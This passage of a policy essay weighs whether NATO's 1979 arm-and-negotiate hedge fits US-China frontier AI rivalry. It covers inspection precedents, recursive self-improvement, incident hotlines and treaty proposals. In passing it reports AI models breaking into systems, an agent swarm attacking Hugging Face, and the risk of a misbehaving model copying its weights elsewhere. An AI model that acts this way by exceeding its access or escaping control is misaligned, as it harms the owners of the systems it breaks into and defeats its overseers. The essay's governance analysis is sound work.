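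The difficulty of separating civilian from military uses is a weak explanation of why control must fail. Vaynman and Volpe code nuclear and chemical technology as inseparable too, yet both came under strict inspection. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 called the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme "scarcely distinguishable" from a peaceful one. Nuclear inspection was feasible because the technology was expensive, rare and kept apart from everything else, so Soviet inspectors could look inside a reactor without learning much about West German tanks.

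The harder question is whether AI is as deeply integrated as Vaynman and Volpe expect. Hickey argues that the answer depends on the stage. In his view, integration matters most when people deploy a model, while distinguishability varies by stage and is most likely to be found in computing power. His argument can be taken further. Millions of people use AI models in offices and armies, which puts deployment in the dead zone. But only a few companies carry out the largest training runs, at a few very expensive sites. Vaynman and Volpe measure integration by cost and range of uses, and by those measures frontier training looks more like nuclear enrichment than electricity.

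The comparison is flawed because the data centre that trains a model may also serve customers and run military software, and an inspector could learn about all three. Enrichment plants don't share buildings with unrelated businesses. Governments could reduce the problem by requiring companies to do their largest training runs at separate, declared sites. That would be expensive and inefficient, but rockets became easier to tell apart because of where their owners put them, so how easily a technology's uses can be distinguished depends partly on what its owners choose to do.

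A cap on training also doesn't require anyone to separate civilian from military uses. If the danger is loss of control, it hardly matters whether a bank or an army ordered the model. Inspectors would need to know how much computing a training run used, but not what it was for. This reduces the difficulty Vaynman and Volpe identify, but only because the cap applies to civilian and military models alike, and companies would bear the full commercial cost.

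Their forecast for AI also goes beyond their data. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, yet they describe AI as an "enabling technology", which sounds like something they would have excluded. The forecast is still a reasonable warning about treaties on military AI, which do have to distinguish military from civilian uses. For these treaties, they suggest regulating what states do with a technology instead of who has it, and admit that this means responding only after the damage is done. The American-Chinese agreement on nuclear decisions was relatively easy to write because launching nuclear weapons has no civilian equivalent.

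### How chemical plants and reactors came under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1993, had to ban chemical weapons without banning the chemical industry. Phosgene, for example, killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The convention therefore counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner keeps it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

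The most worrying chemicals fall into three lists, ordered by risk. The first contains nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Phosgene is on the third, which covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Inspectors may occasionally visit a plant that makes over 200 tonnes of one of these a year, but they must give five days' notice and stay no longer than 24 hours.

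Chemical companies accepted this partly because they had helped to design it. Industry experts advised the negotiators, and governments held trial inspections at working plants before they finished the text. Vaynman and Volpe note that the companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets. They got managed access, which lets a company cover equipment or put away documents unrelated to the inspectors' question, as long as it finds another way to answer that question. Members also had to stop trading certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. This put American producers' exports at risk, so they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty.

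The protections also limit what inspectors can do. The American law that put the convention into effect lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Rules that industry will accept may therefore be too weak to catch a determined cheat.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 brought civilian reactors under inspection. It lets members without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and run reactors if inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can check that none of the material goes into bombs. West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw an advantage in inspection, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it knew that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

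The agency addressed the fear of espionage by limiting inspectors to measuring nuclear material at agreed points in a plant, with help from seals and cameras. Its standard agreement requires it to protect commercial secrets and avoid hampering the industry. The United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to the agency so that German companies would not be the only ones inspected.

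### Which of these arrangements would suit AI?

Much of this would transfer well. An AI agreement could sort training runs by risk, as the convention sorts chemicals, and leave everyone below the top level alone. It would involve far fewer companies than the chemical inspectors deal with across thousands of plants. Inspecting American and Chinese developers on the same terms would answer the complaint that one side's companies bear the burden. Managed access is close to what Daley wants for data centres, and the engineers who build the models would know best what an inspector could safely see. A ban on selling advanced chips to countries outside the agreement would copy the trade penalty, though it would work better on third countries than on China, which Washington already denies the best chips.

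Nuclear-style accounting would not work for model weights. A nuclear inspector compares what enters a plant with what leaves it, and eight kilograms of missing plutonium, about enough for a bomb, is cause for alarm. A developer can copy model weights to another country and still have the originals, so nothing would be missing. Inspectors can track chips and computing time, but those records show how a company made the model, not where it is now.

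The nuclear precedent is also weaker for the United States and China because, as recognised nuclear powers, they choose which of their civilian plants to offer for inspection. The chemical precedent is better. Both countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and already let international inspectors into private factories, so neither can say that foreign inspection of its companies is unacceptable in principle.

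The chemical companies cooperated, however, because the Chemical Weapons Convention let them keep their business. They didn't sell nerve gas, and by 1993 few armies wanted it. Audits, incident reports and bans on particular uses would similarly let AI companies go on selling their best models. A ceiling on training would take away the next model, which their investors are paying for, so the chemical industry's consent is little evidence of whether AI companies would accept one.

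Even the easier bargain took three years to put into practice, during which regulated chemicals such as phosgene stayed the same. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, Congress passed the law that bound American companies 18 months later, and the companies' declarations reached the inspectors only in 2000.

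## Is there time to arm first and negotiate later?

The Cold War hedge could be slow because the missiles hardly changed while the two sides talked. It also had a deadline, since Moscow knew from the start that the first missiles would arrive in 1983 unless the two sides reached a deal before then. Nitze's walk in the woods and the Soviet offers of 1983 came in the last year and a half before deployment. They produced no treaty, but everyone knew the date after which waiting would have worse consequences.

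Frontier AI has no such date. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says new models appear every four months on average, so about a dozen would appear in the time NATO took to get from its decision to its first deployment. No single model is likely to change the balance as visibly as the first Pershing II in West Germany did, so none gives Beijing a reason to settle by a particular day. Washington could create a deadline by announcing that tighter chip export controls would start on a certain date unless China accepted some limit. But McGuire doesn't want to trade the controls, and the November rule on overseas data centres came with three days' notice.

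### Four years at the pace of AI

The usual measure of pace is the time horizon, which is uncertain for the newest models but shows a clearer trend over several years. Anthropic says the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven months previously. The American think tank IFP still uses about seven months. The two rates produce very different horizons over the timetable of the 1979 hedge.

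| Stage of NATO's hedge | Time after the decision | Same stage after a decision in January 2027 | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal talks open | 2 years | early 2029 | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| First missiles arrive | 4 years | early 2031 | about 4,000-fold | 116-fold |
| Both sides sign the treaty | 8 years | early 2035 | 17 million-fold | 13,000-fold |

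*Arithmetic on a trend, not a forecast.*

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, completed tasks that take a person about 12 hours. A 116-fold increase would bring that to eight months of one person's work, and a 4,000-fold increase to about 25 years. In the last row, the faster trend gives tasks of 100,000 years, which is too long for the extrapolation to be meaningful. A 4,000-fold increase in task length also needn't bring a similar increase in danger or military power.

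But even the slower rate is awkward for a hedge on NATO's timetable. If negotiators start drafting an agreement when models can do a day or two of work, and governments sign it when models can do several months of work, it may limit systems that nobody considers worth limiting any more.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The trend could also get steeper. Developers already use AI to build AI. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and build their own successors. According to a note published by METR (2026), some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or only for a process that runs without people.

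Some feedback from AI into AI development clearly exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research Claude carries out. At the level called "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that this level covered 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to rate AI-generated work carries its own risks.

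OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour, although in June they had still contributed less than people did. Agents rarely did high-level planning. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November agents were finishing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failing 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

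These numbers measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. Suppose AI makes nine tenths of a research project ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The project takes 0.1 + 0.09, or 19 per cent, of its former time, so it runs about five times as fast. Even if the automated part took no time, the whole project could go only ten times as fast. Anthropic already faces this problem, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures.

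People still do most of the judging of what to try next, and the evidence on how well models can do it is mixed. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly and had models suggest an alternative. A second model, which was shown how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. On another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the AI's suggestion better only about 20 per cent of the time. Models can therefore often improve on a researcher's mistake, but they are still far from matching good human judgement.

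If AI were already speeding up its own development, capabilities should be rising faster than before. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, whereas Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models began a steeper trend. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds waste and repetition. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American, thinks the big companies are jumping on a "hype train".

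### How strong would the feedback have to be?

The most useful attempt to quantify this is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. The answer depends on the product of three quantities.

1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. The economists set this at 1, because they estimate that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year.
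2. How much better algorithms raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale described earlier that combines many benchmarks. A gain of 1 per cent in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
3. How much more research gets done for each extra point on the index. This is the one they know least about.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires each extra point to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate is 9 per cent. It draws on a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude multiplied their output by four. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, and sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent make a fourfold increase. At that rate, the gains shrink with each round. An improvement of 1 per cent in algorithms leads to a further 0.6 per cent, then less than 0.4, and the total is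 a little over twice the original gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may be above it. The threshold is also uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. With that change, the formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. However, research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, and this pushes the threshold back up. A fair reading of the evidence is that the loop is not yet sustaining itself but is getting stronger. That is not a safe basis for planning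 several years ahead, and two of the economists say in the METR note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Outsiders may not learn quickly if that changes. METR's evaluators had unusually close access to the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's researchers had seen the evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret it. Beijing would have to guess because it has less access than METR.

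### What a loop would do to a small lead

If American and Chinese models improve at the same rate, an eight-month lead stays an eight-month lead. If the length of the tasks they can do doubles every four months, the American models can do tasks four times as long as the Chinese ones can. Now suppose a strong feedback loop cuts an American company's doubling time to one month while China's stays at four. Six months later, the American models have doubled six more times and the Chinese ones one and a half times, so the gap has grown from fourfold to about 90-fold. At its own pace, China would need another 26 months to reach the level the American models have at that point.

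That is slightly more than the largest lead McGuire hopes to get from tighter export controls, and it would appear in less than half the time the Soviet delegation stayed away from Geneva after its walkout. Each government's reasons for wanting a deal would also change during the talks. Before the loop starts, each may fear that the other will get there first, and Daley thinks an agreement needs that kind of uncertainty. Once one side pulls ahead, it has less reason to accept limits, while the other has more reason to want them but little to offer in return, and might consider sabotage instead. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power, and that there would be less time to put safeguards in place.

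The example assumes that the loop stays in one country. China might steal the methods or start its own loop a few months later, and a shortage of chips could slow the leader down. Goldstein overstates the speed when he writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the innovation timeline will shrink from months to seconds, because a system that designs its successor still needs time to train it on chips. But a loop only has to be faster than diplomacy, which is slow, to undermine the hedge.

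### The objection depends on the forecast

How serious this is depends on when, if ever, AI takes over most AI research. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously. Both companies benefit from seeming close to success. In a simple METR model cited by IFP, AI automates over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. At the slow end, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2026 expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

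The dates are for different events. The panel's definition requires AI to beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could take over AI research well before it meets that standard. The dates are still far enough apart to call for different policies.

| If the change comes in | Where a hedge begun in January 2027 would be on NATO's timetable | What that means for the hedge |
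|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Formal talks have not opened | Negotiating later means negotiating after the event |
| 2032 | The rival is returning after a walkout | The hardest bargaining coincides with the fastest change |
| 2050 | The treaty is 15 years old | Arming first is feasible |

On the first forecast, Washington would have to negotiate at once, with the lead it already has, and on issues that two governments can settle in months. On the last, it could build up its strength, wait for better verification methods and pick a good moment. But its current lead would be less useful as insurance, because an eight-month lead in 2026 is little guide to who will be ahead in the 2040s, when China will have had two decades to improve its own chips. People who agree about what happened in the Cold War can therefore reasonably disagree about the 1979 sequence, which may seem sensible to someone who expects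 2050 and reckless to someone who expects 2028.

A government can plan for more than one forecast. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and practised forecasters 8 per cent, that growth in effective compute (chips and better algorithms combined) would speed up threefold by 2029. Even 8 per cent is a large risk for a policy that would probably fail if growth sped up that much. The main argument for waiting to negotiate is still the British warning of 1978 against negotiating too early, but it is weaker for the United States, which is already ahead.

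More time might not be a good thing. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes arguments on both sides. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable than a slow one. Miles Brundage thinks the greater danger is speed, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps is probably right that uncertainty causes miscalculation. But her argument requires the race to be transparent as well as fast, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that competition works against transparency. A fast, secret race would have both the uncertainty and the corner-cutting.

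### Could a crisis speed things up?

Governments can move quickly when they are frightened. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following June, they signed the Hotline Agreement, which set up a direct communications link between their capitals, and in August 1963 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. If a crisis could produce two agreements in under ten months, perhaps AI negotiators don't need eight years.

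Most of the work on the test ban predated the Cuban missile crisis. Scientists from East and West had met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to discuss how to detect nuclear explosions, and formal talks on a ban began that autumn. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a treaty that would leave underground tests legal. The Soviet Union rejected it, but when negotiators met in Moscow the following July, they agreed on much the same terms in less than two weeks. They could move that fast because they had dropped the question of inspections, which had blocked a full ban, and each side could detect the banned kinds of test from outside the other's territory. The hotline needed even less preparation, since it put no limits on either side and both leaders had just found out how slowly their messages travelled in an emergency.

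The agreements were also modest. Both countries went on testing underground and building missiles, and they didn't agree to cap their strategic weapons until SALT I in 1972, nearly ten years after the crisis. So the record suggests that a crisis can lead to quick agreement on communication and on rules that each side can check for itself, but not that it can quickly produce limits on the weapons themselves.

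The reporting channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 gives AI something like the hotline, but AI has much less of the groundwork that preceded the test ban. Researchers have drafted treaties, but no government has adopted one as its position. Engineers have tested sensors on single chips, but not in a rival's data centre. AI also has no obvious equivalent of atmospheric testing, which both sides wanted to stop and could detect from abroad, except perhaps training at the very largest sites. IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre now and using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This would be roughly equivalent to the work done in 1958 towards the test ban. If a crisis came before anyone had done it, frightened leaders would have little ready to sign.

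The summer of 2026 gave a small indication of how companies and governments might respond to an AI accident. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were followed by the companies' pauses, the White House Accord and the channel with China. It is hard to say how much of this the incidents caused, but voluntary promises and a way to report trouble are about what one would expect after a mild scare.

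A worse accident might achieve more, but it might be harder to learn from than the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 American photographs showed the missiles, and both leaders understood what would happen if somebody fired them. After an AI accident, the developer might blame a badly configured test, as Anthropic did, and a rival government might conclude that it was more careful than the developer. If the damage crossed a border, the victims might mistake it for an attack. A government could also hide an accident in its own laboratory, as the Soviet Union hid the cause of the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk for 13 years.

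Waiting for a crisis to prompt negotiation is risky because nobody can control how severe it will be. It has to be bad enough to frighten two governments but mild enough for both to survive. Kennedy put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Both governments also had time to act on what they had learned, because the missiles of 1963 were much the same as those of 1962. At the current pace, AI companies would release about two more generations of models in the nine months after an accident, and either generation could cause another.

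## Which parts of the hedge still work for frontier AI?

In 1979, NATO talked to a rival it did not trust, prepared both for a deal and for no deal, made a conditional offer, used its missiles as leverage, and set a deadline. A government could do most of these things separately. Some depended heavily on the five conditions: a state owns the arms, can trade them away, can build them safely, and can count and check them, and the arms change slowly enough to negotiate over. Others hardly depended on them, so parts of the hedge may work for AI even if the whole does not.

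### Talking without trust

Two governments can talk without having anything to trade or any way of checking on each other. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and held no second round while President Biden was in office. That July, China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Yet in November Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement required little of either government, since neither planned to give that decision to a machine, but they agreed to it even after the main nuclear talks had stopped.

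Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would be useful even without an agreement, because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry, quoted in 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold another exchange by November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, both commitments were part of an eight-point consensus that also included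 a $30 billion arrangement to cut tariffs. It helps that trade negotiators meet often, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the AI talks too.

The results of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November are unclear. Bessent said afterwards that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. In the same interview, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he gave a narrower version that did not mention minor operations, saying that "no major military operation" should start without a human. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had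 insisted that regulation would help China. Trump gave no details of the guardrails or the timing of any negotiations.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange due by November. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the exchange for the 27th, apparently of November. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. Citing the South China Morning Post, it also reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

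Talks between the US and China have continued despite tighter chip controls and a change of US president, but so far they have produced little of practical use. Chris McGuire, who wants more pressure on China, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

### Confidence-building measures

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that these arrangements are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to escalate. The arrangements have no verification or enforcement, and they don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, but the lack of limits matters less when the aim is to prevent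 escalation. China has its own reasons to want them. In a 2021 position paper, it recognised that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, and Lonergan says it also worries about the security of the Communist Party's rule.

The Cold War hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Without the message, Soviet officers watching the planes might have thought the United States was joining the war. In 1971 the two governments promised to notify each other at once of any accident that risked a nuclear explosion. The next year they agreed on rules for warships and aircraft operating close together, and their navies kept reviewing incidents together even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan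 had damaged most other contacts.

Some of these measures later helped arms control. At Stockholm in September 1986, 35 countries agreed to announce large military exercises in advance and to accept a few inspections a year that the host could not refuse. The Soviet Union let foreign inspectors check military activity on its territory a year before it signed the INF Treaty. Washington and Moscow also set up two communication centres, which opened in 1988 and carried the notifications the treaty required.

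Communication failures are just as relevant to AI. The hotline did not help during Able Archer in 1983, because American leaders didn't realise how alarmed Moscow was and so saw nothing to explain. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish instruments had picked up the fallout two days later. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

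An AI channel would have to avoid all three problems. The US and China haven't publicly defined what would count as an incident, but VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports three analysts' views. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks anything that affects nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

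It is easy to tell when a reporting threshold based on harm has been crossed, but the report may come too late. A threshold based on access would give earlier warning, but it would produce many more reports, and each could reveal a weakness to the other side. A reasonable compromise would be to report any unauthorised access to power grids, hospitals or military networks, and only serious harm elsewhere.

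Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had made it public, so an American official on the hotline that week would have had little to tell Beijing. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a similar break-in was not deliberate. The developer's logs might provide that assurance, but sharing them would reveal a lot about the model.

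### Changing what is armed

In the earlier payoff table, most of the value of NATO's hedge came from insurance. Arms can provide insurance even if a state can't trade them away, but they must be reasonably safe to build, and frontier AI may not be. A government could therefore get its insurance from different arms.

The United States could protect model weights from theft, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, hire people who can test models, and fund research on verification. Securing weights helps prevent the sudden loss of a lead and makes it harder for a misbehaving model to copy itself elsewhere. Defences against disease help against attacks by China or terrorists and against natural epidemics. Verification research is most valuable if Beijing wants a deal, but even without one, American regulators could use the resulting devices to check American companies.

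Suppose that such defences raise the value of having no deal from 0 to 2, where a full build-up would raise it to 4. With even odds of a deal, defence plus talks is then worth 6 and the full hedge 7. If a catastrophe counts as −100, the build-up loses its advantage once it adds one percentage point to the risk, compared with two points when the alternative was having no defences. If arming also raised the chance of a deal from 20 to 50 per cent, the build-up would lose its advantage at 3.4 points of added risk instead of 5. The value of 2 is invented, but any positive value makes the riskier build-up harder to justify.

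Defences such as patched software and vaccine factories protect much better against criminals, terrorists and a rival that is somewhat ahead than against a rival with a decisive advantage. They might help very little in the worst case that supporters of a lead have in mind, in which China builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. Defences also carry some risk to the side that builds them. The best tool for finding weaknesses in software may be a frontier model, so a company could describe almost any new model as defensive.

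The Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote its 2026 report after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The report makes 23 recommendations, including extending the American lead and preparing for verification. IFP's criteria favour measures that would be useful even if automated research turns out to be harmless. A stricter test for the hedge is whether a measure also helps if China refuses to bargain, without making AI development more dangerous.

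| IFP's recommendations | If China bargains | If China refuses | Added self-hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency about automated research (2) | Both sides have better facts | Washington sees trouble at home earlier | Little |
| Government testing, risk guidelines, clearer agency roles, intelligence (4) | Washington knows what to ask for | Washington knows what it faces | Little |
| Verification research, including a fully verifiable data centre (6) | Makes limits possible | Helps check American companies | Little |
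| Cyber and biological defence (2) | Useful | Useful | Little |
| Securing weights, tracking chip sales (2) | Supports a count of chips | Protects the lead | Little |
| Joint work with China and other countries' AI institutes (2) | Prepares an agreement | Still useful with allies | Little |
| Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, countering distillation (3) | Something to trade, if Washington is willing | Slows China | None directly, but more hostility |
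| More electricity and data centres (2) | Makes a limit costlier to accept | Extends the lead | Yes, if used to train stronger models |

*Numbers in brackets are recommendations.*

Eighteen of the 23 pass comfortably. Testing is also cheap. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to get at least $84 million a year, which is less than the price of 3,000 H100 chips.

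Export controls are harder to judge. They slow China without requiring the United States to build anything, so they add no self-hazard and may reduce the danger from Chinese projects. They could also have a large effect. *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, in The Straits Times, reports IFP estimates that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. Washington is now trying to close both routes. But export controls also increase hostility, which makes builders less careful in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

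More electricity and more data centres most clearly fail the test, because most of the extra compute could go into stronger models. IFP's partial answer is for the government to set thresholds for dangerous automated research. A company that crossed one would have a reason to move staff and compute to safety research or to spreading the use of existing models. New data centres could pass the test under such a rule, but none exists yet, so it would be sensible to set the thresholds before subsidising data centres.

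### Offers with conditions

NATO offered to cancel its missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. Such an offer needs something that the government can deliver and the rival can see, but it doesn't need a build-up. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and Washington, London and Moscow signed the test ban within two months. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from service around the world and invited Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev responded with similar steps eight days later.

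That is fast enough even for AI, but the 1991 promises did not include inspections, and the United States later accused Russia of not keeping all of them. Bush could accept that risk because the United States had little military use left for the weapons. An unverified offer is safest when the side making it would be content to keep its half even if the other side did not.

Washington cannot credibly offer to have OpenAI or Anthropic slow down without a law that binds them, but it does control its own armed forces, chip licences and testing institute. It could promise to report AI incidents for as long as Beijing did the same, or let Chinese engineers inspect the verifiable data centre that IFP wants in return for access to a Chinese one. It could also keep AI out of a specified step in nuclear command, and withdraw that promise if China would not match it. None of these measures would limit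 frontier training, but they would show whether either government keeps small promises before anyone relies on a larger one.

The United States and China already deal with each other this way on trade. On 24 November, China extended its pause on export restrictions for gallium, germanium and antimony days before it ran out, even though Washington had just tightened the rules on chips. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was being patient and still had "many options". Each side can withdraw its concession, so neither has to trust the other much. Such an exchange is harder to arrange for AI training, because nobody can yet measure a rival's restraint the way customs officers can count gallium shipments.

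### Leverage and deadlines

Using a lead as leverage depends on all five conditions, and frontier AI meets none of them well. A lead may still help by making the stronger side willing to talk. Kyle Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve discussions on AI. This is plausible, and it may be the main diplomatic use of the present lead, but it doesn't explain why Beijing would give anything up in those discussions.

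Beijing's mild response to the November chip rules isn't good evidence of leverage either. Xi has a party congress in 2027 and wants stable relations until then, and there is no sign that China conceded anything on AI because of the rules. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200 chips because it was building its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Access to chips keeps some bargaining value as long as China is in fact that far behind.

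A deadline works only if something unwelcome will happen on a known day unless the rival agrees, and frontier AI has no such date. The trade truce had one, 10 November 2026, but the two governments moved it to 10 January 2027. Governments tend to move a deadline when it suits neither side. NATO's date was harder to move because factories were building the missiles and host countries were preparing bases.

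An agreed trigger might replace the date. The two governments could decide now that if one country's AI system broke into the other's critical infrastructure, its developer would stop using it and share the relevant logs. Such an event is easier to recognise than a level of ability. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, warned in Hong Kong that the leading companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. The trigger is a sensible precaution, but unlike NATO's deadline, it puts no pressure on either side to settle beforehand.

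### Slowing down while staying ahead

Several rival plans keep some parts of the hedge and replace others. Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) changes it least. He wants companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as banks sometimes give their supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

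In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants to work with China on safety while keeping export controls.

The American lead is too short for this. If the United States is eight months ahead and delays a critical ability by a year, China gets it four months before the United States, unless export controls slow China down too. So the year or two has to come from a much longer lead or from China's cooperation. The response in Hong Kong was discouraging. Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked institute on AI strategy, said evidence and market forces,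 not powerful figures with vested interests, should set the pace.

Amodei can reply that evaluators and audits are worth having whatever China does, and that a delay of a few months still fits within the lead. Gao said any restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is close to Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement, and it may be a better subject for talks than the general pace of AI.

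### Stopping both sides

The treaty drafted at MIRI would end the arming half of the hedge for every country. It limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations, which would remove most of the danger that a country's own AI development poses to itself. Because the limit binds both countries, neither would need a lead as insurance. The most serious objection is that a country could cheat with a thousand chips in an ordinary building. If one secret project could win everything, complying would be a huge risk.

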